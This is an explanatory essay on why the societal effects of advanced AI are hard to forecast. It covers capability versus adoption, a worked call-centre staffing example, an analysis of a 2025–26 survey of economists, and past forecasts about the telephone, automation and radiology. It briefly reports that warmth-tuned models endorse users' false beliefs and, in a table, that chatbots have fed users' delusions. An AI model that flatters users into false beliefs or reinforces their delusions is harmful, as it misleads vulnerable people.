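# Predicting the societal effects of advanced AI when its interactions with the world are poorly understood

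## What has to be predicted: capabilities, adoption and societal effects

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that can do a wide range of mental work, such as answering questions, writing software, reading contracts and booking travel. Some forecasts are about what these systems will be able to do and when. Others are about how society will change once people use them, including what will happen to jobs, prices, public trust or security. A forecast about society has to start from some view of what the systems can do, but it also has to account for how customers, employers, regulators and competitors will react.

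A *capability* is something an AI system can do under stated test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Adoption*, also called diffusion, is the spread of AI use among people and organisations. A *societal effect* is a change in an outcome such as employment or trust, compared with what would have happened without the AI systems. The comparison is needed because outcomes also change for other reasons. A call centre that shrinks after installing a chatbot might have shrunk anyway because sales fell or the work moved abroad.

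### From a capability to an effect

Several steps lie between a capability and an effect, and different people decide each of them. Take an AI system that can answer most customer-service queries, and a retailer whose 80 agents answer 100,000 queries a month. (The retailer is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

The developer decides what the system can do. A forecaster needs to know what share of queries it resolves, at what price, and how costly its mistakes are. Test scores provide only part of this information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and in use. In one example relevant to call centres, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points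 more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

*Deployment* is the step of building the system into a product or workflow. Here the retailer's managers decide, with their lawyers' oversight. The forecaster has to predict which queries they will hand over to the system, and whether they will let it issue refunds or only explain the refund policy. How long deployment takes depends a good deal on who has to approve it. Bengio and colleagues report that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years while regulators approve them, clinics integrate them and physicians learn to work with them.

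Adoption depends partly on customers, some of whom will ask for a person at the first prompt. It also depends on other retailers, because a change inside one firm barely affects national statistics.

Adoption then changes how people behave. Customers who get an instant answer may ask about things they would never have queued for. Managers may dismiss agents, stop replacing those who leave, or move them to harder complaints, and they are poor at predicting which they will do. *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 32 percent of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce head count, while 14 percent of respondents a year later reported a reduction. Of the 2026 respondents, 39 percent expect cuts over the next year. Because respondents judged for themselves which cuts were due to AI, these figures show how far expectations exceeded reported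 cuts but are weak evidence of AI's true effect.

The societal effect is the combined result of all these choices. Nobody decides it, and it can be surprising. At six minutes each, the retailer's 100,000 monthly queries take 10,000 hours, which requires 80 agents who each spend 125 hours a month answering them. In tests the system resolves 80 percent of queries. Suppose the managers give it only the simple topics, which make up 60 percent of queries, and three in four customers stay with it. It then resolves 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 36 percent of all queries. Those are the short ones, so the rest average 7.5 minutes and the retailer needs 64 agents, rather than the 16 (20 percent of 80) that a hasty forecaster would predict from the test result. If instant answers also lead customers to send 25 percent more queries, of the same mix as before, the retailer needs 80 agents again.

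| What the forecaster assumes | Queries a month | Left to people | Minutes each | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 100,000 | 100,000 | 6 | 80 |
| Test score applies to every query | 100,000 | 20,000 | 6 | 16 |
| Partial deployment and uptake | 100,000 | 64,000 | 7.5 | 64 |
| The same, and customers ask 25% more | 125,000 | 80,000 | 7.5 | 80 |

The last three rows have the same capability but different *interaction models*. An interaction model is an account, explicit or assumed, of how AI systems in use change what people, firms, institutions, markets and other AI systems do, and so produce societal effects. The forecaster who went straight from 80 percent to 16 agents also had an interaction model, because they assumed that nobody would react.

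Predicting societal effects takes more than extrapolating the technology. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks), estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They think it highly plausible that today's AI capabilities will become a cheap commodity even if the best systems stop improving. They add that working out how this would affect the economy and job markets "requires further assumptions", for which they refer the reader to other work.

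Bengio and colleagues say that AI's effect on the labour market depends on how capabilities develop, how quickly people and firms adopt the systems, and whether the systems replace workers in existing tasks, make them more productive or create new tasks for them. Institutions also shape the result through incentives and policies that steer AI development toward replacing workers or complementing them.

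### Three stages, and two dates 69 years apart

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a shorter chain with three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability but broad effects have not yet appeared. *Societal transformation onset* is when the capability begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. The scheme has no separate stage for the reactions of customers, managers and rivals. These occur between deployment and transformation, and an interaction model has to connect those two stages.

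Separating capabilities, adoption and societal effects resolves some disagreements. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The time between these stages is less clear. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after initial adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and with the possibility that sufficiently capable systems will help deploy themselves. But the ChatGPT figure measures the time from release to use, while the electrification figure measures the time from use to effect, so fast uptake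 of a chatbot is weak evidence that productivity or employment will change quickly.

Some societal effects do not require wide adoption. For example, a single criminal group could use an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose basing safety and security measures on AI capabilities, while labour and education policy can respond to observed economic change.

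The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching that point by 2047 and a 50 percent chance of the full automation of labour by 2116. One year earlier the two dates had been 2060 and 2164, so the first forecast moved by 13 years and the labour forecast by 48.

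Respondents may have had adoption in mind when they thought about labour, or they may have given two inconsistent answers. The medians are compatible with either, so the 69-year gap is not a reliable estimate of how long deployment takes. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the gap to deployment, saying that the labour target requires economic deployment as well as capability, but elsewhere they list it among framing effects, as evidence that the wording of a question changes the answer. An earlier survey of 352 researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a gap, with respondents putting full automation of labour 122 years away but high-level machine intelligence in 2061.

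Even careful writers can mix up definitions of what is being predicted. In their chapter on surveys, Sarma and colleagues define the 2047 milestone as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a less demanding definition that comes from a different survey. In 2024 war games that they cite, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

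### Wrong numbers and wrong models

*Parameter uncertainty* means not knowing the right numbers to put into a model whose form people accept. One example is the share of the retailer's customers who stay with the system. If that share could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, and the volume of queries stays fixed, the number of agents the retailer needs ranges from 67 (at 60 percent) to 61 (at 90 percent).

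*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which causes, feedbacks and actors belong in a model. One structural question is whether customers ask more when answers come faster. In the retailer's case, including this effect raises the predicted number of agents from 64 to 80, well outside the range produced by uncertainty about uptake. The model might also need to include a rival that automates first, cuts its prices and takes the retailer's customers, or shoppers who use AI assistants to pursue more refunds than they would have the patience to seek themselves. Adjusting the uptake figure cannot account for either possibility.

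A forecaster can have structural uncertainty without a shortage of data, or the reverse. If the retailer doesn't know how many queries arrive in Polish, it can count them for a week without changing its model. Suppose instead that it logs every query for a year and finds that volume has risen by 25 percent. Faster answers may have prompted new questions, sales may have grown, or the system may be failing unnoticed, so that customers write twice about the same problem. All three explanations fit the total, but they imply different staffing for the following year. Another year of totals would make the growth rate more precise without showing which explanation is right. The retailer could learn more by giving a random half of its customers slower replies and checking whether they ask less. It has no data on reactions that have not yet begun, such as the refund-chasing assistants.

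Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Suppose a labour ministry must decide this year whether to pay for retraining the country's customer-service agents. The union expects firms to keep the savings from AI and cut staff. The employers' federation expects cheaper service to bring in new business and create jobs, and the ministry's economists will not put odds on either outcome. Averaging the two forecasts would describe an outcome that neither side expects. Such disagreement is common among professional AI forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

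### Stating a question about effects

"Will AI destroy jobs?" is hard to answer mainly because it is so vague that yes and no can both be correct. A usable question specifies the outcome, the population, the date, the scenario without AI used for comparison, and the assumed level of AI capability.

A forecast first has to specify the outcome it predicts. "Jobs" might mean posts, hours, vacancies or pay, and these may not change together. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had declined by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent.

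The population studied matters at least as much. According to the same review, two national-level studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible relationship between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment. Other research found that employment fell among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, because a decline among a small group of young workers hardly changes a national total.

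The question should set a date, because without one a forecaster can always claim that the predicted effect is still to come. It is harder to specify the comparison without AI, which nobody can observe, so the question should say how to estimate it. Comparing retailers that installed the system early with those that installed it late would mislead if the early ones took customers from the late ones. The late ones would then cut staff, and AI would appear to protect jobs. Comparing customer-service work with a less exposed occupation avoids this problem, but it assumes that the two occupations would otherwise have followed similar paths.

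Stating the capability turns the answer into a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. If the capability fails to arrive, the forecast lapses, and nobody mistakes an error about technology for an error about society. With all five fixed, the question might read:

> If by the end of 2027 a system on general sale resolves 80 percent of ordinary customer-service queries without human help, by what percentage will the number of customer-service agents employed in the United States on 31 December 2029 differ from what it would have been if no employer had used AI to answer customers?

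A forecaster should give two numbers or ranges, one for employment with the systems and one for employment without them. The forecaster can eventually check the first against official statistics. The second will remain an estimate, but writing it down reveals the interaction model, because the forecaster then has to explain the difference between the two. The labour ministry would also want to know where agents who lost their jobs are working a year later, since total employment can hold steady while many people are out of work.

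## Whether effects are harder to predict than capabilities

The usual argument that effects are harder to predict than capabilities is that effects depend both on capability and on how AI interacts with the world. Measures of AI capability have followed fairly regular trends that forecasters can extend, but forecasters know much less about the interactions. A forecast of effects therefore carries all the uncertainty of a capability forecast and a good deal more.

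Only some effects of advanced AI are harder to predict than its capabilities. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) is probably not one of them, though it is among the effects people most often try to forecast. Economists also dispute whether their disagreements come from different models of how AI interacts with the world.

### How regular the capability trend is

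The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score is well suited to forecasting because it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's latest estimate.

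The trend line is short, though, and it starts after a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extending the old trend for two years from April 2024 would have given a forecast 14 points too low, about a year's progress at the new pace. The old trend contained no information about the new kind of model, so capability forecasts face structural uncertainty too.

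Other measures show a similar pattern. The research group METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Progress on that measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI advises caution with its index for the years before 2023, so it is hard to say how regular the earlier trend was.

Even a perfectly straight capability trend would leave out much of what a forecaster of effects needs. Globaia, which charts the index, describes the scale as linear but arbitrary, so only the distance between two models is meaningful. Nobody can convert 14 points into the share of customer queries that a retailer's system will resolve. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) proposes that this mismatch between standard tests and economic tasks is a central reason AI's economic impact remains unclear while its capabilities plainly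 improve. If so, some of our apparent ignorance about how AI interacts with the world is actually ignorance about its capabilities, which better tests could reduce.

### Stable totals and AI's contribution to them

Past values of aggregates such as GDP growth are a good guide to future ones. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares nine forecasts of United States growth for 2025–2029 from government agencies, banks and other bodies. Eight lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year, and the ninth is 2.8 percent. Growth averaged 2.4 percent in the most recent five years, and even the post-war boom of 1951–1973 averaged only 4.06 percent. A forecast of 2 percent made with no knowledge of AI is therefore unlikely to miss by much. By contrast, the pace of capability progress nearly doubled in 2024.

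An outcome can be predictable even when one of its inputs is uncertain. Economic growth, for example, is a total across thousands of industries, so a bad year for one partly offsets a good year for another. AI may also have very little effect on the total, in which case a large error in predicting AI would cause only a small error in predicting growth.

But this forecast is accurate without containing any information about AI. Suppose growth in 2025–2029 turns out to be 2.5 percent a year. AI may have added nothing, or it may have added a full percentage point while an ageing population and trade wars took a point away, as the surveyed economists mention they could. The total is enough for a finance ministry estimating tax revenue, but the labour ministry deciding on retraining needs to know AI's contribution, which no statistical office can observe.

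AI's contribution is much less certain, as one estimate in the paper illustrates. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 if progress is rapid. They start from the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62 percent in February 2026. Economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55.0 percent with rapid AI progress and 59.2 percent with slow progress. Applied to 270 million adults, the difference of 4.2 points gives about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. This figure counts people who have left the labour force, which is not the same as jobs lost. It also compares rapid progress with slow progress instead of with no AI, and even in the slow scenario AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the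 gap is not a cleanly identified causal effect.

Forecasting from base rates also assumes that the future resembles the past in the relevant way. In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate with Matt Clancy about whether AI could bring growth of about 20 percent a year, Tamay Besiroglu argues that economic growth has accelerated by about this much before, and that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates. Clancy grants that such accelerations have happened. The East Asian cases are weak support, since those countries were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. The older accelerations are better evidence that growth need not stay near 2 percent. The base rate is still a very good starting point for a forecast to 2030.

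### Two explanations for the spread of forecasts

Forecasts of AI's contribution to economic growth vary widely, unlike forecasts of total growth. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham tabulates published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between such forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

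Cunningham attributes this spread mainly to disagreement about how capable AI will become, rather than to economists' poor understanding of how AI interacts with the economy. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He argues that forecasters largely share the same economic logic, and that the questions he calls economic, such as how fast AI spreads and how well its services substitute for human ones, matter less. If he is right, forecasters who agreed on AI's future capabilities would agree on most of the rest.

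The claim is partly right. Estimates near the bottom of his table assume that AI affects a small share of tasks over the next decade, while those near the top assume that it eventually does nearly all of them. But these assumptions aren't only about capabilities. The lowest estimate, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, assumes that AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks. That figure is the 20 percent that AI could help with multiplied by the 23 percent of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years. Profitability depends on wages and the cost of installation as well as on what the system can do.

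Economic theory doesn't settle how AI will interact with the economy either. Karger and colleagues note that standard models don't determine the short-run effect of rapid technological change on employment, partly because automating some tasks makes others more valuable. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms as teams whose members have uneven abilities. Because people have different weak spots while copies of one AI model share theirs, a well-assembled human team can beat an AI system that is more competent than the team's members. In the paper's model, capabilities can rise quickly with little economic change, and market structure can move in one direction and then reverse as AI improves. If the real economy behaves this way, forecasters can't use the last effect to predict even the direction of the next one.

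### The survey

To test Cunningham's claim, Karger and colleagues asked people for forecasts of both AI capabilities and their effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of well-known economists, and the rest work on AI or on growth and technology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, nevertheless describes the group as leading economists. The economists who took part were younger and more European as a group than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers.

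Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
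| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

According to the instructions, the scenarios described capabilities, and regulation or integration problems could delay the use of those capabilities. An ability counted only if an AI system could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes under each scenario. They also made unconditional forecasts, based on everything they believed.

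The four groups' median unconditional forecasts of growth for 2025–2029 are all between 2.4 and 2.5 percent a year. The economists' main reasons why better AI would not raise growth further were slow diffusion, adverse demographic and political trends, and shortages of energy and chips. Their median 80 percent range is 1.0 to 4.0 percent unconditionally and 1.2 to 5.5 percent under rapid progress. Even the AI experts forecast growth of only 3.7 percent under rapid progress.

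### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, to find out where the disagreement comes from. For each respondent, they fitted two normal curves to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of growth, one for the unconditional forecast and one for the forecast that assumes rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues had not asked for percentile ranges under slow or moderate progress, so they merged those two scenarios and calculated the missing curve by subtraction. For example, an economist who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects growth of 3.5 percent if it happens and 2.6 percent overall, must expect 2.5 percent otherwise, because 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.6. The same method gives a variance, which came out negative for some respondents. A variance can't be negative, so either their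 answers or the fitted curves were inconsistent, and Karger and colleagues dropped these respondents. For the 2030 growth forecasts, this removed 7 percent of economists and 38 percent of the public.

Then they pooled everyone's curves. Drawing a growth rate from the pooled distribution is equivalent to picking a scenario at random according to the average probabilities, picking a forecaster, with more weight on those who think that scenario likely, and drawing from that forecaster's curve for the scenario.

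The paper illustrates the split with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

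On average they give rapid progress a probability *p* of 0.25. Pooled mean growth is 7.6 percent under rapid progress, where A counts four times as much as B, and 2.24 percent otherwise. The gap between these means, *g*, is 5.36 points. The variance *between* scenarios is

> p(1 − p)g² = 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² ≈ 5.39

The variance between scenarios is 89 percent of the total of 6.05. Part of it comes from A and B's disagreement about how likely rapid progress is, and equals the variance of their two probabilities times *g*², or 0.0225 × 28.7 ≈ 0.65. The rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The variance *within* scenarios also splits into disagreement between A and B about growth in a given scenario and each one's own uncertainty about it.

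| Source of variance in growth forecasts | A and B | Economists, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's doubt about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's doubt about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

A and B fit Cunningham's description because they disagree mostly about the AI. The real economists disagree mostly about what growth would be in a given scenario. That disagreement accounts for 94.9 percent of the variance in their growth forecasts and is some 50 times as large as their disagreement about which scenario will happen. Disagreement within scenarios is also the larger of the two for every other group and outcome that Karger and colleagues analysed. For AI experts forecasting labour force participation in 2050, it accounts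 for 61.7 percent of the variance, while disagreement about the scenario accounts for 0.7 percent.

### What the decomposition measures

The 94.9 percent of variance that falls within scenarios includes ordinary economic noise, so it does not measure uncertainty about AI's effects alone. A recession in 2028 would lower growth however capable AI became, and a careful forecaster allows for one in every scenario.

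How much the spread widens under rapid AI progress is a better guide to the uncertainty about AI's effects. For 2030 growth, the standard deviation is 1.36 percentage points under slow or moderate progress and 1.98 under rapid progress. If ordinary noise is equally large in both cases and independent of AI, the additional variance is 1.98² − 1.36² ≈ 2.1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The average economist expects rapid progress to add about 1 point of growth. On this rough calculation, the uncertainty about the contribution is larger than the expected contribution, even though respondents could take the capability as given. This is the survey's best support for the view that effects are hard to predict, and the headline shares don't show it.

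The 16.1 percent also includes disagreement about ordinary economics. Two economists who disagree about immigration will give different growth forecasts whatever they think of AI. Of the 16.1 percentage points, 10.5 come from the merged slow and moderate scenario. After adjusting for how likely each scenario is, the standard deviation of economists' central estimates is about half a point in that scenario and about one point under rapid progress. The disagreement roughly doubles when AI becomes much more capable, so some of it is about AI's effects, but the 16.1 percent overstates how much.

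Disagreement within scenarios also includes some disagreement about capabilities. Economists differ most about the probability of slow progress, which a quarter of them put at 17 percent or less and another quarter at 60 percent or more. Because Karger and colleagues merged slow with moderate progress, this dispute about capability counts as disagreement within a scenario. It makes little difference for 2030, since the median growth forecasts under the two scenarios are 2.0 and 2.6 percent, and it can explain only one or two of the 16.1 points.

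It could matter much more for 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and anyone forecasting 2050 has to guess what another twenty years of progress will bring. Two economists who both assume rapid progress to 2030 may differ about 2050 because one expects progress to stall. The decomposition treats this as a disagreement about economics, so the large shares for 2050, such as the 61.7 percent for participation, are poor evidence against Cunningham.

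Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who assume "rapid" progress may picture different AI systems, because each scenario bundles research, programming, creative work and robotics. They think this has little effect, since respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also suggest that respondents may have anchored on the historical data the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. After seeing 45 years of growth between 0 and 5 percent, respondents may be reluctant to forecast 15 percent.

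### Why the size of the gap decides the result

The biggest problem is that the decomposition measures disagreement about capability in units of economic growth, so it needs a conversion factor. That factor, *g*, is the difference in mean growth between rapid progress and all other cases, and it comes from the respondents' own forecasts.

The lower and upper quartiles of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress are 6.7 percent and 20 percent. How much this disagreement affects expected growth depends on the gap between growth with rapid progress and growth without it. If the gap is 1 percentage point, moving from one quartile to the other changes expected growth by 0.13 points, which nobody would notice in the statistics. If the gap is 10 points, the same move changes expected growth by 1.3 points, more than half of current growth.

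The formula for the variance between scenarios shows the same thing. For economists *p* is 0.14, so a gap of 1 point gives 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 out of a total of 2.23, or 5.4 percent, close to the 5.1 percent that Karger and colleagues report. A gap of 10 points, with the variance within scenarios unchanged, gives 12.0 out of 14.2, or 85 percent. Disagreement about which scenario will happen would overtake disagreement about growth within scenarios at a gap of about 4 points. That threshold is probably too low, because people who expected a larger gap on average would also disagree more about its size. Still, if economists expect highly capable AI to change growth little, their disagreements about AI capability will almost necessarily add little to their disagreement about growth.

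Two features of the study keep the gap small. Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10 percent in the pooled distributions to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, and some AI experts forecast growth well above that cap. The researchers also say that their sample and scenarios may leave out the most extreme views of rapid progress.

Two other comparisons in the study don't rely on the decomposition. Economists who give rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. A separate panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than the main sample did but made much the same economic forecasts. Both results fit the claim that beliefs about capability don't drive these people's economic forecasts. But neither shows that the forecasts should depend so little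 on capability, because both results, like the decomposition, reflect the small effect that respondents expect from rapid progress.

Cunningham, and Karger and colleagues, may therefore both be right about the forecasters they studied. Cunningham's table includes models in which AI raises annual growth by 18 or 30 percentage points, and for people who believe such models, growth depends almost entirely on whether that AI arrives. Karger and colleagues surveyed people who mostly expect AI to add a point or two. The two groups may have different capabilities in mind, since the survey's rapid scenario stops short of machines that can do everything people do, the usual assumption in models of explosive growth. Or they may disagree about how far slow adoption and shortages would hold back even very capable machines. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it has no scenario in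 which AI can do all human work.

Cunningham does not appear to have answered the survey directly. In a later draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that after two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks that this might happen and that "things would go bananas". One economist's change of mind is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that some survey respondents nominally accepted the rapid scenario and then forecast an economy much like the present one. The respondents could reply that they did think it through, and that power stations and factories take years to build however capable the software is.

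A forecaster who uses these results should try other values of *g* besides the economists' estimate of about 1 point, because the case for preparing for rapid progress depends heavily on *g*. A 14 percent chance of rapid progress adds 0.14 points to expected growth if *g* is 1 point, and 1.4 points if *g* is 10.

AI Frontiers is more hopeful. It traces the spread of forecasts to three assumptions, including how much work AI can automate, and each implies predictions that people can already test. The survey's forecasts will take longer to test. By 2030 the growth figures will show who best forecast overall growth, but of the forecasts made for each scenario, only those for the scenario that occurs can be scored. Economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14 percent, so their forecasts for it, which were their least certain, will most likely go untested.

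## How earlier predictions of technology's effects turned out

Most forecasts about rapid AI progress cannot be checked for years, but people have been predicting the effects of new technology for well over a century, and many of those predictions have already proved right or wrong. To assess one, we can ask what the forecaster predicted, whether the capability arrived, and whether the predicted effect followed. If the effect did not follow, we can ask which step between the capability and the effect went differently from what the forecaster assumed. Checking whether the capability arrived matters because a forecast that failed only for lack of the technology is not evidence that effects are hard to predict.

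| What people predicted | Did the capability arrive? | Did the effect follow? | What the forecast missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870s–1890s: telephones will bring concerts and news into the home | Yes | For a few thousand subscribers | Radio did it better |
| 2013: computers could take over 47% of US jobs in a decade or two | In part | Employment grew | Firms do not automate everything they could |
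| 2016: AI will outdo radiologists, so stop training them | In part | Posts and pay rose | Reading scans is only part of the job |
| 2024: AI fakes will disrupt elections | Yes | Audits found no large effect | Fakes were already cheap |
| Chatbots will feed users' delusions (few predicted this) | Yes | Documented cases, unknown rate | Long, intimate use by vulnerable people |

### The telephone

Late in 1876, in the most famous misjudgement of the telephone, William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patents for $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, he asked what use his company could make of "an electrical toy". Western Union had more than 7,000 telegraph offices at the time, and its traffic had grown by over 300 percent in a decade. But within about a year the company was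 in the telephone business with equipment by Bell's rivals Elisha Gray and Thomas Edison, and it left only under a legal settlement in 1879.

Many of the telephone's enthusiasts wrongly expected it to become a broadcasting medium. Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the line, and an early transmission from Boston to New York carried an organ playing "Yankee Doodle" to an audience. In Hungary, a telephone newspaper founded in 1893 offered news, share prices, concerts and lectures to more than 6,000 subscribers. Telephone broadcasting worked and some people paid for it, but radio then did the same thing without wires. Nobody could have predicted that by studying only the telephone.

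The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led a study of what people between 1876 and the Second World War had expected of the telephone, published in *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977) and *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He found that the better forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis, asking what a service would cost and who would pay for it. One of them was Alexander Graham Bell, who in an 1878 prospectus for British investors described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them.

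Bell also had the patents and a company to build that network, so his success is weaker evidence of foresight than an outsider's would have been. Pool wrote that "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", and the telephone's effect on cities shows why. Telephones made skyscrapers practical, since messengers no longer had to carry every note up and down, but they also let firms and families move out to the suburbs. Someone who predicted in 1880 that telephones would concentrate cities would have been right about one of these effects, but historians still can't say precisely how much each contributed.

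### Jobs at risk and the radiologists

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features of each job, such as the need for manual dexterity, originality or persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70 percent.

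This was a capability forecast. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would automate, which would depend on wages, regulation and other factors. Many readers still took the figure as a forecast of job losses, and so far it has been a poor one. US payrolls grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025. The number of heavy-truck drivers, whose work was given a 79 percent probability of being automatable, rose from about 1.6 million in 2013 to about 2 million in 2023. Driverless trucks had barely begun commercial service by 2025, so in this case the capability was missing too. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), by Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found little sign that job losses had accelerated in occupations that supposedly faced automation.

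Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk was more useful than their headline figure of 47 percent. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanese, in the OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using risk scores derived from Frey and Osborne's labels. Employment grew by 6 percent in the high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in the low-risk ones. Automation may not explain the difference, because many of the high-risk occupations were already in slow decline. Still, the ranking could have been of some use to a student choosing a career, while a finance minister who took the 47 percent literally would have prepared for mass unemployment that didn't come.

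In late 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Within a few years, AI systems matched radiologists at spotting particular conditions on test images, but in 2021 none could do a radiologist's whole job.

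In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), an essay for Works in Progress, Deena Mousa reports that US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by 2025, yet only 48 percent of radiologists in a 2024 survey used AI at all. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and average pay reached $520,000, up 48 percent on 2015. Demand for radiologists remained strong, so the collapse that would have justified Hinton's advice to stop training them had not happened. We can't tell from these figures what radiologists would have earned without AI, and an ageing population needs more scans in any case. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult, perform procedures and take legal responsibility, and faster reading can increase the demand for scans.

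Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His outer limit of ten years falls at the end of 2026. Even if his prediction comes true by then, his advice to stop training radiologists was poor, because a doctor who started training in 2016 qualified around 2021 and has worked in a market short of radiologists since.

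### Fakes in elections, and delusions

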